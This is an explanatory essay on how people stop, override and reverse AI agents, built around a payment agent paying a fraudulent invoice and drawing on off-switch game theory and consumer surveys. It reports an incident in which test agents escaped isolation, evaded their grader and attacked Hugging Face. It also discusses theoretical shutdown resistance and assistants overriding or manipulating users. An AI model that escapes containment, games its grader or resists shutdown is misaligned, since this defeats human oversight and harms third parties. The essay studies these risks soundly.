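# Stopping, Overriding and Reversing AI Agents: Human Oversight and Accountability

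## What does it mean to stop, override or reverse an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions in the world. For example, it can place an order for stock, while a chatbot can only explain how to do so. Companies now use agents to write and run software, answer customers, file expense claims and pay bills, often with nobody approving each step. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor an agent and change or end what it does.

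Stopping or interrupting an agent means halting it while it is acting. Overriding it means disregarding its decision or replacing that decision with a person's. Reversal, also called undo or rollback, means undoing an action or its effects after the agent has acted. These powers are not interchangeable. For example, stopping an agent does not return money it has already transferred.

Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its guidance for companies, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that nobody has settled exactly where ordinary software ends and an agent begins. Still, the working definitions overlap. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) emphasizes that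 the model directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. By that test, a program that pays every registered bill on its due date is automatic but not an agent.

Suppose a furniture workshop with nine employees has an agent that reads emailed invoices, compares them with the firm's orders and pays suppliers from its bank account. One morning a fraudster emails an invoice for €8,400 that looks like the timber supplier's usual bill but gives the fraudster's account number. Some commercial products come close to this set-up. The finance-software company Ramp sells agents that recommend which bills to approve and, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents*, analyse 63 pieces of data to flag suspicious invoices and changed supplier details. Ramp says they flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices for early users in 90 days.

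### The loop, and where a person can step in

Agents work in a cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside OpenAI's coding agent, and the workshop's agent would follow the same pattern. The software sends a language model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something specific, such as open a file. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a response contains no tool call.

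For the false invoice, the cycle might run four times. The model requests the email and receives its text. It requests the matching order and receives a real one, because the fraudster copied a real order number. It requests a transfer of €8,400 and receives the bank's confirmation. Finally, it writes a closing message that the timber invoice has been paid. A longer job can involve hundreds of tool calls before the user receives any message.

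To act on a bank account, the model produces text that names a tool and the inputs for it, and other software carries out the request. Engineers call that software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the layer through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. Most human control happens after the model makes a request and before the harness carries it out. For example, Anthropic's developer documentation describes functions that can intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs.

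Blocking a tool call prevents that action, but the agent continues its cycle. The model receives the refusal as the tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. If the workshop's bookkeeper refuses the bank transfer, for example, the agent might next try to pay the same bill by card.

### Before, during and after a payment

The earliest way to control an agent is to limit it before it starts. The workshop's owner can withhold the payment tool, so the agent reads invoices and prepares payments but cannot make them. She can also set a ceiling on payments or restrict transfers to a list of accounts the firm has checked. IMDA advises companies to build such limits into the system's access controls rather than only writing them into the agent's instructions, which an agent may bypass or "forget". One of its case studies describes Terminal 3, a Hong Kong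 data-privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent can use and how much it can transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

A list of checked accounts would have caught the false invoice with nobody watching, but a ceiling of €10,000 would have let it through. Limits catch the errors that somebody foresaw, and even then they can be exceeded. For example, the spending cap in Anthropic's developer kit, which applies to the cost of running the model and not to supplier payments, takes effect only after a response arrives and its cost is known, so the total can exceed the cap.

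An approval prompt is an agent's request for permission before it takes an action. In Anthropic's products, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". "Always allow" is a form of auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. IMDA recommends approval before irreversible actions, including payments, permanent deletion and sending communications. It also recommends refusing the action by default when no human approver can be reached.

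The content of an approval prompt matters as much as having one. A person asked "Pay €8,400 to the timber supplier?" is likely to say yes, but may phone to check if the prompt adds that the supplier has never used this account. Anthropic also introduced an option to approve a whole plan at once, partly because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. This moves the person's attention from the single step to the strategy, which suits many tasks but not this one, because a plan to "pay the six invoices due this week" would look sound and would not show the account number.

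Once the agent is under way, the remaining choice is to stop it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems and separated interruption, which pauses or ends the agent's activity, from takeover, in which the user assumes direct control of the task. The paper points out that the value of either depends on whether the system aborts at once or finishes the current step. If the bookkeeper presses stop while the agent is still comparing the invoice with the order, the €8,400 is not sent, but if the bank has already accepted the transfer, she prevents only the later payments in the queue.

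After that, the only option is reversal. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, whose mistakes are easy to fix, with one that sends emails to outsiders. The workshop can change the invoice back to "unpaid" in its own ledger in a second, but this doesn't return the money. To recover it, the workshop must ask the bank to recall the transfer, and whether that works depends on the receiving bank and on how fast the fraudster has moved the funds.

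An override can happen at more than one of these moments. The bookkeeper overrides the agent if she replaces the account number in the approval prompt with the correct one, or if she stops the agent and pays the real supplier herself. If she only stops the agent, the invoice remains unresolved, and the agent may propose the same transfer again when it resumes. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes systems whose automatic decisions a user can correct, override or compensate for afterwards. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act lists intervening, reversing, overriding and disregarding as abilities that overseers need.

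### From approving every step to watching a log

How many of these powers a person uses depends on how the firm has arranged the work. Scales for describing this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. The levels of driving automation for cars are a related scale. Feng and colleagues proposed five levels for AI agents, each named for the role left to the user. The last column of the table below applies these five levels to the workshop.

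| User's role | What the person sees | What the person can do | The €8,400 invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Their own work, with the agent's suggestions beside it | Direct every step; the agent acts only on request or after approval | The bookkeeper makes the payment and the agent fills in the form |
| Collaborator | A shared plan and the agent's progress | Edit the plan, divide the tasks, take over at any time | The agent matches invoices to orders; the bookkeeper keeps the payments |
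| Consultant | The agent's plan, its findings and its questions | Comment, ask for changes, pause; perhaps not take over | The agent asks how to treat the new account number, then carries on |
| Approver | The plan, for information only, and requests at obstacles or preset points | Approve, reject, supply a password | The agent pays unless a rule, such as "new account", calls for approval |
| Observer | An activity log | Switch the agent off | The payment appears in the log |

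Three broader terms map onto this scale. Human in the loop, in the strict sense, means that the agent cannot act until a person agrees, as at the operator's end of the scale. Many writers use the phrase more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises force; and machine learning, where the person supplies feedback for training. Monitoring by exception, often called "human on the loop", means that the agent acts by default and a person looks only at flagged or unusual cases. Under full autonomy, the observer has only a log and, in the version Feng and colleagues describe, an emergency off-switch.

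Monitoring by exception covers two situations. In the first, the flagged payment waits for the bookkeeper's answer, so she is in the loop for that payment. In the second, the payment goes out and an alert reaches her at the same time or later, so she can only stop what follows and try to reverse what has happened. Both depend on the payment being flagged, and Feng and colleagues treat it as an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the false invoice triggers no alert, the bookkeeper is no better placed than an observer.

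Some losses build up through transactions too small to stand out. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted stock competently, but it also repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. By the end of the month, the machine had lost money. A rule that flags any single large payment would miss this kind of loss, but a limit on total losses or a person checking the weekly figures might catch it.

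The people who build or configure an agent choose its place on the scale. Their choice need not depend on how capable the agent is, and it can differ between tasks. Dayos, an enterprise software company in IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is feasible. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and waits for an engineer's approval. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The workshop could divide its agent's tasks in a similar way, letting it read invoices freely and pay small bills to known accounts automatically, but requiring approval for everything else.

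The scale is limited as a measure of safety because it records when the agent consults a person but not how carefully that person reviews the proposed action. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

### Who holds the powers, and who answers

In the workshop, the bookkeeper is both the user, who gives the agent its task, and the overseer, who is assigned to watch it and intervene. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents routinely merge these two roles, because the person trying to get work done also receives the approval prompts. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a user can also be another agent that requests a service, so "the user approved it" could mean that the firm's purchasing agent approved a payment and no person saw it.

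The workshop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority. Its owner decides what the agent may do and can cut off its access to the bank. The provider is the company that developed the agent and put it on the market. It decides which controls exist, so the bookkeeper can use a stop button only if the provider has built one. A separate company often supplies the language model. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the model's provider usually has more technical expertise, but that firms closer to the work know better how people will use the agent, and that the model's provider cannot fully anticipate the risks of a particular set of tools. The AI Act gives "provider" and "deployer" precise legal meanings. Public authorities are neither, and they intervene by giving orders to companies, not by using the agent's controls.

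The loss of the €8,400 raises separate questions of responsibility, accountability and liability, which people often treat as one. Responsibility concerns whose task it was, and here the bookkeeper's job was to check payments that the agent flagged. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for the outcome, with consequences if the answer is inadequate. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Contracts and law determine whether the loss stays with the workshop or passes to the software company or a bank.

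The answers can be different people. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. The bookkeeper may have done everything her role required, since she received no alert. The owner would still have to explain to her business partner and an unpaid timber supplier why the agent could pay an account that nobody had checked.

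## Why is the power to intervene treated as a core requirement?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) observes that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Four arguments support giving people the power to intervene, even though a stop button or an approval prompt takes money to build and time to use, and firms buy agents largely to save time. First, a person can catch what an agent's instructions left out. Second, the person an agent acts for has a right to say no. Third, stopping a system limits the damage if it pursues the wrong aims. Fourth, people can usually be held responsible only for what they understand and control. These arguments start from different premises, and they do not all call for the same controls.

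### Correcting errors when instructions are incomplete

Suppose the owner of the furniture workshop told her agent to pay any invoice that matches an order, but did not think to tell it to query a changed account number. Anthropic's vending-machine agent had similarly modest instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000. A person with the power to refuse individual orders could have blocked the fish order without having foreseen it.

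*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this reasoning into a small mathematical model of when a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off.

The game lasts one round and has two players, a human and a machine, with one possible action. The human knows what the action is worth to her. The machine has only a probability estimate of that worth, but its goal is to do as well as possible for her. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

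Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| The machine's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Ask an overseer who never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask an overseer who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 8 − 12*e* |

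Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A perfect overseer approves the good actions and refuses the bad ones, so asking her has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The difference of 4 is the expected loss that her refusals prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Asking is better even when the machine is confident. If the action were good with probability 0.99, the expected value would be 9.7 for acting and 9.9 for asking.

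However, the refusal has to carry information about the action. A faulty switch that cuts the power half the time, regardless of the action, would reduce the value of waiting to 2, which is worse than acting.

A real overseer sometimes blocks good actions and sometimes allows bad ones. If her error rate is *e*, the first kind of error reduces the value of asking her by 8*e* and the second reduces it by 4*e*. Asking her is then worth 8 − 12*e*, which exceeds the value of acting without asking, 4, only if *e* is below one third. At an error rate of 10 per cent, asking is still worth 6.8. An overseer who approves everything makes only the second kind of error, and asking her is worth 4, the same as having no overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and argue that a responsible car would not offer its passenger an off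 switch at all.

One third is not a general threshold, because the overseer has to be more accurate when the machine is more confident. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Asking gains so little that if Alice errs more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

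### What the result depends on

The machine's estimates also have to be sound. Suppose the action is really good with probability 0.8, but the machine puts the figure at 0.99 and its overseer errs 5 per cent of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and asking about 9.4, so its overconfidence leads it to bypass its overseer, when acting is really worth 4 and asking 7.4. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) uses several worked scenarios to show that a programmer's error in the machine's model of human values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Neth points out that the approach was attractive because designers would not need to specify human preferences correctly, but if overseers sometimes err, designers must give the machine a correct starting estimate of those preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise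 concludes that, with a fallible human, a machine keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty makes a machine more willing to wait but less useful, so simply making it less certain is not a solution. They also found that this loss of usefulness grows as the machine has more actions to choose from. Their calculations assumed that humans make mistakes mostly in unimportant cases. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error.

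In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Code for the old system is worth +3 on that system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. Code for the new system is worth +5 on that system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes.

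If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. So an assistant can have a good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person who lacks information. But if it could tell her which code it has, she could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. This is another reason to show a changed account number in the approval prompt. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the two a limited way to communicate can make the assistant defer less under the best joint policy.

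Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, test a version of the off-switch game that lasts longer and in which answering carries a penalty. The off-switch game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In a game of 100 rounds, an assistant that receives a shutdown command after its first proposal has a reason to stay on, because its second proposal might be welcome. Adding a "wait" reply, which rejects the proposal without ending the session, removes that reason. If an interface offers only "approve" and "shut down", users have to choose "shut down" both to reject a proposal and to end the session.

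Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. A machine that values information has reason to get Alice's answer, but if it rates her as unreliable enough, it will calculate that booking the hotel is the better option even after she says no.

This arithmetic can help people decide when an agent must ask. The workshop's owner can estimate how often a payment to a new account is fraudulent, how much she would lose and how reliably her bookkeeper would spot the fraud. The arithmetic does not describe how current agents work internally. As Neth notes, nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected value.

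### Respecting the wishes of the person acted for

The off-switch game treats a refusal as evidence of what a person wants. If Alice turns down a hotel she would have enjoyed, her refusal counts as an error. But the holiday and the money are hers, so an assistant that booked the room anyway would wrong her, however much she enjoyed the stay. On this view, her refusal is binding even when she is mistaken about her own interests.

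The two arguments lead to different conclusions when an agent is very sure of itself. An example from the discussion of Freedman and Gleave's post is an assistant convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the assistant may decide that she is biased against admitting to plain tastes, and serve vanilla. It can disregard her request if her power to override it exists only to improve its estimate of what she wants, because that estimate is already settled. But it must serve chocolate if she has that power because the choice is hers.

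This argument has limits too. It applies only to adults who are able to make the decision, which excludes the toddler in the car, and only to decisions that are theirs to make. The workshop's owner may cancel an order that the agent is about to place, but her wishes do not entitle her to withhold payment for timber that has already arrived. People can also choose not to be asked. If the owner lets the agent pay small bills automatically, prompting her for each one would go against her wishes. Respect for her wishes therefore supports giving her a power to intervene that she may leave unused, but it does not require her to approve every step.

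A user's approval means less if the agent has influenced it. Neth mentions the worry that an assistant might have an incentive to change Alice's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. She could then approve every booking, and her power to refuse would do little to protect her.

### Containing harm when the aims may be wrong

Both arguments so far apply to an agent that is trying to help but makes a mistake. Being able to stop an agent also matters if its aim is wrong, perhaps because the developer trained it badly or an attacker tampered with its instructions.

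In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' ability to attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another set up a message board, reached the open internet and tried to evade the program that graded them. About 700 helped break into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly out of interest in how the grading program worked. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

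In that case the stop worked before anyone understood what the agents were trying to do. The main strength of the argument from containment is that a stop can work without that understanding. An overseer can halt a break-in if she recognises that it is happening and has a way to end it, whereas correcting a payment requires knowing which account is right.

However, the off-switch theorem assumes a machine whose goal is the human's benefit. A machine with almost any other goal has a reason to stay on, since, in a line by Stuart Russell that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Nayebi, in *Core Safety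 Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a formal solution that ranks deference to people and preservation of the switch above the agent's task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. Engineers would still have to build a system that has those priorities. Cutting off the agent's bank access or network connection depends less on the agent's aims, although a capable agent may look for ways around that too.

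Another objection is that a system that accepts correction can also be changed for the worse. The blog post *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to a critic who complained that AI safety researchers call a model dangerous if it fights attempts to change its values and easily turned evil if it does not. The post argues for correction because a model's values may be wrong to begin with. But the critic has identified a real risk, since a fraudster with the bookkeeper's password could approve payments just as she can. The argument therefore supports a power to intervene only if there are limits on who holds it. The power to stop an agent is safer to share widely than the power to redirect it, because a thief who can only stop payments cannot send any to himself.

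### Keeping someone answerable

When the €8,400 goes to the fraudster, the workshop's owner has to explain why, but it is harder to decide whether anyone deserves blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the widely held view that it is just to hold a person responsible only if she had suitable control over what happened. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives.

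Matthias explains that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the instructions for use, which specify how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and his firm loses a lot of money. No operator gave a bad command. The manufacturer's software was sound, but the lift had since changed its own settings, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the result. Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. Society could avoid it by giving up learning machines, but he does not consider that realistic.

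If Matthias is right, adding an overseer with a stop button will not always close the responsibility gap. He holds that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than its operator, or that works too fast and with too many variables, such as a system that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. An overseer of such a machine would not actually control it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Blame may then fall on whoever was closest to the system when the harm occurred.

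The main reply to Matthias is that he should look for control earlier, when somebody chose to install a lift that learns by trial and error or connected the workshop's agent to a bank account. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, which says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. The reply works when people could have foreseen the kind of risk, even if they couldn't have foreseen the particular failure. It is weaker for a harm that no careful buyer or manufacturer would have thought of.

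Another reply separates blame from payment. Some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. So a court could make a company pay without finding that anyone was to blame. Matthias himself notes that when nobody is at fault for an accident, society spreads the cost through insurance and taxes. Insurance would cover the workshop's loss, but the owner would still have to find out why the agent paid and what to change.

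His argument also fits some current agents less neatly than it fits the lift, since a language model's settings usually stay fixed while it works. The agent's behaviour is still hard to predict, but because it depends on emails, web pages and tool results that its developer cannot inspect in advance.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent the gap by design. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners endorsed it before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because she might press a button by reflex when a light comes on, or lack the information to judge what the system is doing. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

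The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts changed, its behaviour would change too. The paper's example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The workshop's agent fails in the same way if it looks only for a familiar layout and a valid order number. The owner pays the supplier because it delivered timber and is owed money, but such an agent would also pay the fraudster, who delivered nothing and is owed nothing.

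The second condition, tracing, requires that people can trace any outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who can properly bear responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases involving many people. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do. If he checked properly and the system still failed, its designers or mechanics may be responsible. They have a duty to build the system so that he can make this check. In the workshop, tracing would lead to the owner if she knew that the agent ignored account numbers, and perhaps to the provider if its documentation hid this.

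Critics can ask whose reasons the system should track. The owner wants to delay payments, the supplier wants prompt ones, and a tax authority has its own rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their definition leaves room for this dispute, and that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) identifies an ambiguity in their account and tries to resolve it so that designers can apply it. No system responds correctly every time, so somebody must also decide how much reliability is enough for a given task.

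Tracing has a weakness too, because it requires a person who understood the system well enough to answer for it, and Matthias argues that no such person exists for some machines. The condition does not create one, but it does give a reason not to deploy an agent until someone qualifies. That may be hard to arrange when many firms each supply a part.

Neither of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control strictly requires a stop button. They allow that a system can meet this standard even if it does not always follow its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of others, such as its designers or legislators. A stop button helps accountability when it gives an informed person a real chance to change the outcome.

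### The costs of intervening

Stopping a system can do harm, and so can failing to stop it. Perez's simplest example is the red button beside an escalator, which anybody may press. Pressing it unnecessarily can injure riders, because the steps halt at once. Failing to press it can be worse. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. Agents present similar risks. Stopping a payroll agent halfway through its run could leave half the staff unpaid, and restarting it carelessly could pay those already paid a second time.

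People also overrule correct decisions. In the worked example, good actions are four times as common as bad ones, so refusals of good actions account for two thirds of the loss from a fallible overseer. Even if she erred only 10 per cent of the time, about three in ten of her refusals would block something worthwhile. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight can add inaccuracies and biases of its own. Their most demanding standard of oversight therefore requires people to correct the system's errors and leave its sound decisions alone, well enough that people and system together outperform either alone.

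The most common objection is that constant supervision can make a machine useless. Matthias discusses a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to verify each diagnosis would solve the problem of responsibility, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless.

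The off-switch arithmetic can include the overseer's time and attention. If each question uses 1 unit of value, asking is worth 7 − 12*e*, and it helps only if she errs less than a quarter of the time. If each question uses 4 units, even a perfect overseer adds nothing. A five-minute phone call is a small effort to check a single payment of €8,400 to an unfamiliar account, but for a €12 box of screws from a known supplier, the time may be worth more than preventing the mistake.

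These objections apply more strongly to requiring approval for every step than to the power to intervene itself. Each approval prompt interrupts users, whereas a stop button takes almost no effort until they press it. This is a reason to keep prompts for irreversible actions, as IMDA recommends, and to rely on limits and a stop button for the rest.

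## What do users say they want?

Most people have never let an agent handle their money, so surveys about control mostly record what people expect to want. One of the most detailed is *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) by Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products and campaigns for consumers. The research institute NORC surveyed 4,073 US adults for it in September and October 2025.

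One example of an agent in the questionnaire was an AI that notices a low bank balance and moves money from savings to avoid an overdraft. Respondents then saw a list of safeguards and ticked any that would make them more comfortable with agents making financial decisions for them.

| Safeguard | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Speaking with a human at any time to override or stop the agent | 47% |
| Approving each action before it happens | 45% |
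| Full reimbursement if the agent makes a mistake | 44% |
| Easily undoing any action | 43% |
| Disputing or appealing any action | 42% |
| Testing for accuracy | 39% |
| A clear explanation of each decision | 38% |
| Use of only the data the person agreed to share | 36% |
| Testing that finds the agent unbiased | 32% |
| Review by another person before the decision is final | 32% |
| Regulation by a government agency | 23% |
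| Nothing would make me comfortable | 25% |

Respondents chose the option of reaching a human who can override or stop the agent most often, but by a narrow margin. Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so another sample could easily have put the top few answers in a different order. The percentages for the eleven safeguards add up to 421, and only about 72 per cent of respondents chose any, so those who did chose nearly six each on average. The figures therefore show how many people would welcome each safeguard, but not which one they want most.

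The top answer also covers several different wishes. Someone who wants an emergency stop would choose it, and so would someone who is tired of chatbots and wants to talk to a person on the phone. Respondents had encountered chatbots more often than any other form of AI at financial companies, and 42 per cent of those who had encountered one disliked the experience, while 36 per cent liked it. The list did not include a stop button that works without a human at the other end, so the survey does not show how many people want one.

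Forty-five per cent of respondents chose to approve each action themselves, but only 32 per cent chose review by another person. This fits the argument that a person's refusal matters because the money is theirs. If people only wanted to catch errors, a competent reviewer at the bank should reassure them about as much as their own approval.

Only 1 per cent of respondents said they had ever used a financial service in which AI acted for them without fixed rules. Consumer Reports found that most of the services they described were ordinary automation, such as overdraft protection. Another 29 per cent of respondents were unsure. The answers are therefore better evidence of what might persuade people to try an agent than of what they would value after using one for a year.

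How much control people want also depends on what the agent does. When asked about agents that do not need approval for each action, 32 per cent of people were comfortable with one that moves money between their accounts to avoid fees, while 74 per cent were uncomfortable with one that applies for a loan when it decides they need credit. People were more comfortable with AI that blocks activity. 62 per cent were comfortable with a system that flags possible fraud and freezes the account if necessary, although such a system could freeze an account by mistake.

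### Asking before acting

According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten people prefer agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if asking makes the agents slower. The project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries.

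People who have had time to discuss the subject give similar answers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 participants from the United States and India received balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial tasks, but open to them with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. At Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* forum, participants from Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa were positive about agents but less comfortable with autonomous work they could not see.

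The first of these forums had partners with a commercial interest in the findings, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Meta's summary, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), emphasises that people were more open to autonomy when they had final approval. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance. One of these organisations, the Collective Intelligence Project, also developed its own survey in close partnership with the forum, so the two results are not fully independent.

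Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested how much approval affects people's willingness to use an AI service. For its *AI Consumer Research*, the polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts in April 2026. Each person read about three versions of one of five services, such as managing insurance. Of those surveyed, 36 per cent said they would use a version in which the AI only made recommendations, and 30 per cent would use one in which it could also act but had to ask permission each time. For the most autonomous version, in which the AI acted on rules set in advance and told the customer what it had done, the figure was 20 per cent.

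Requiring permission raised the share of people willing to use the service by half, from 20 to 30 per cent, but 56 per cent still said they would not use it. For insurance, the version that asked permission was 15 percentage points more popular than the autonomous one, but for moving money between accounts it was only 5 points more popular. Everyone read the three versions in order of increasing autonomy, so people could see that each went further than the last, which may have exaggerated the differences.

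Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that three-quarters of online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent that pays on its own, even if they could set spending limits and rules first.

People can want an agent to ask first, for example before using their bank account, even if they think AI judges better than humans. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 38 per cent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The organisation's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28 per cent of participants thought an AI system should in some cases override established rules or authorities. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* notes that how much oversight people ask for often varies with whether their society tends to trust institutions or technology.

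### What people mention without prompting

A list of safeguards reminds people of things they might not have thought of themselves. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) used a more open question in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They showed 289 US adults one task from each of nine areas of life, including travel, health and personal finance, and asked how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. Those who wanted the AI to do at least a little of a task then described in their own words how it should do it.

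Only 8.8 per cent of the 2,156 usable answers mentioned keeping a right to review, approve, override or make the final decision. One person wanted the AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". About twice as many answers, 17.2 per cent, stressed accuracy, reliability or safety, and 48 per cent were requests for the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result.

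The 8.8 per cent probably understates how many people want control. Two-thirds of the answers asked the AI to help, suggest or work alongside the person, and someone who asks for suggestions still makes the decision without having to say so. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps some authority over it. Still, the contrast with the 47 per cent in the Consumer Reports survey suggests that many people approve of an override when they see one on a list but do not think to ask for it unprompted.

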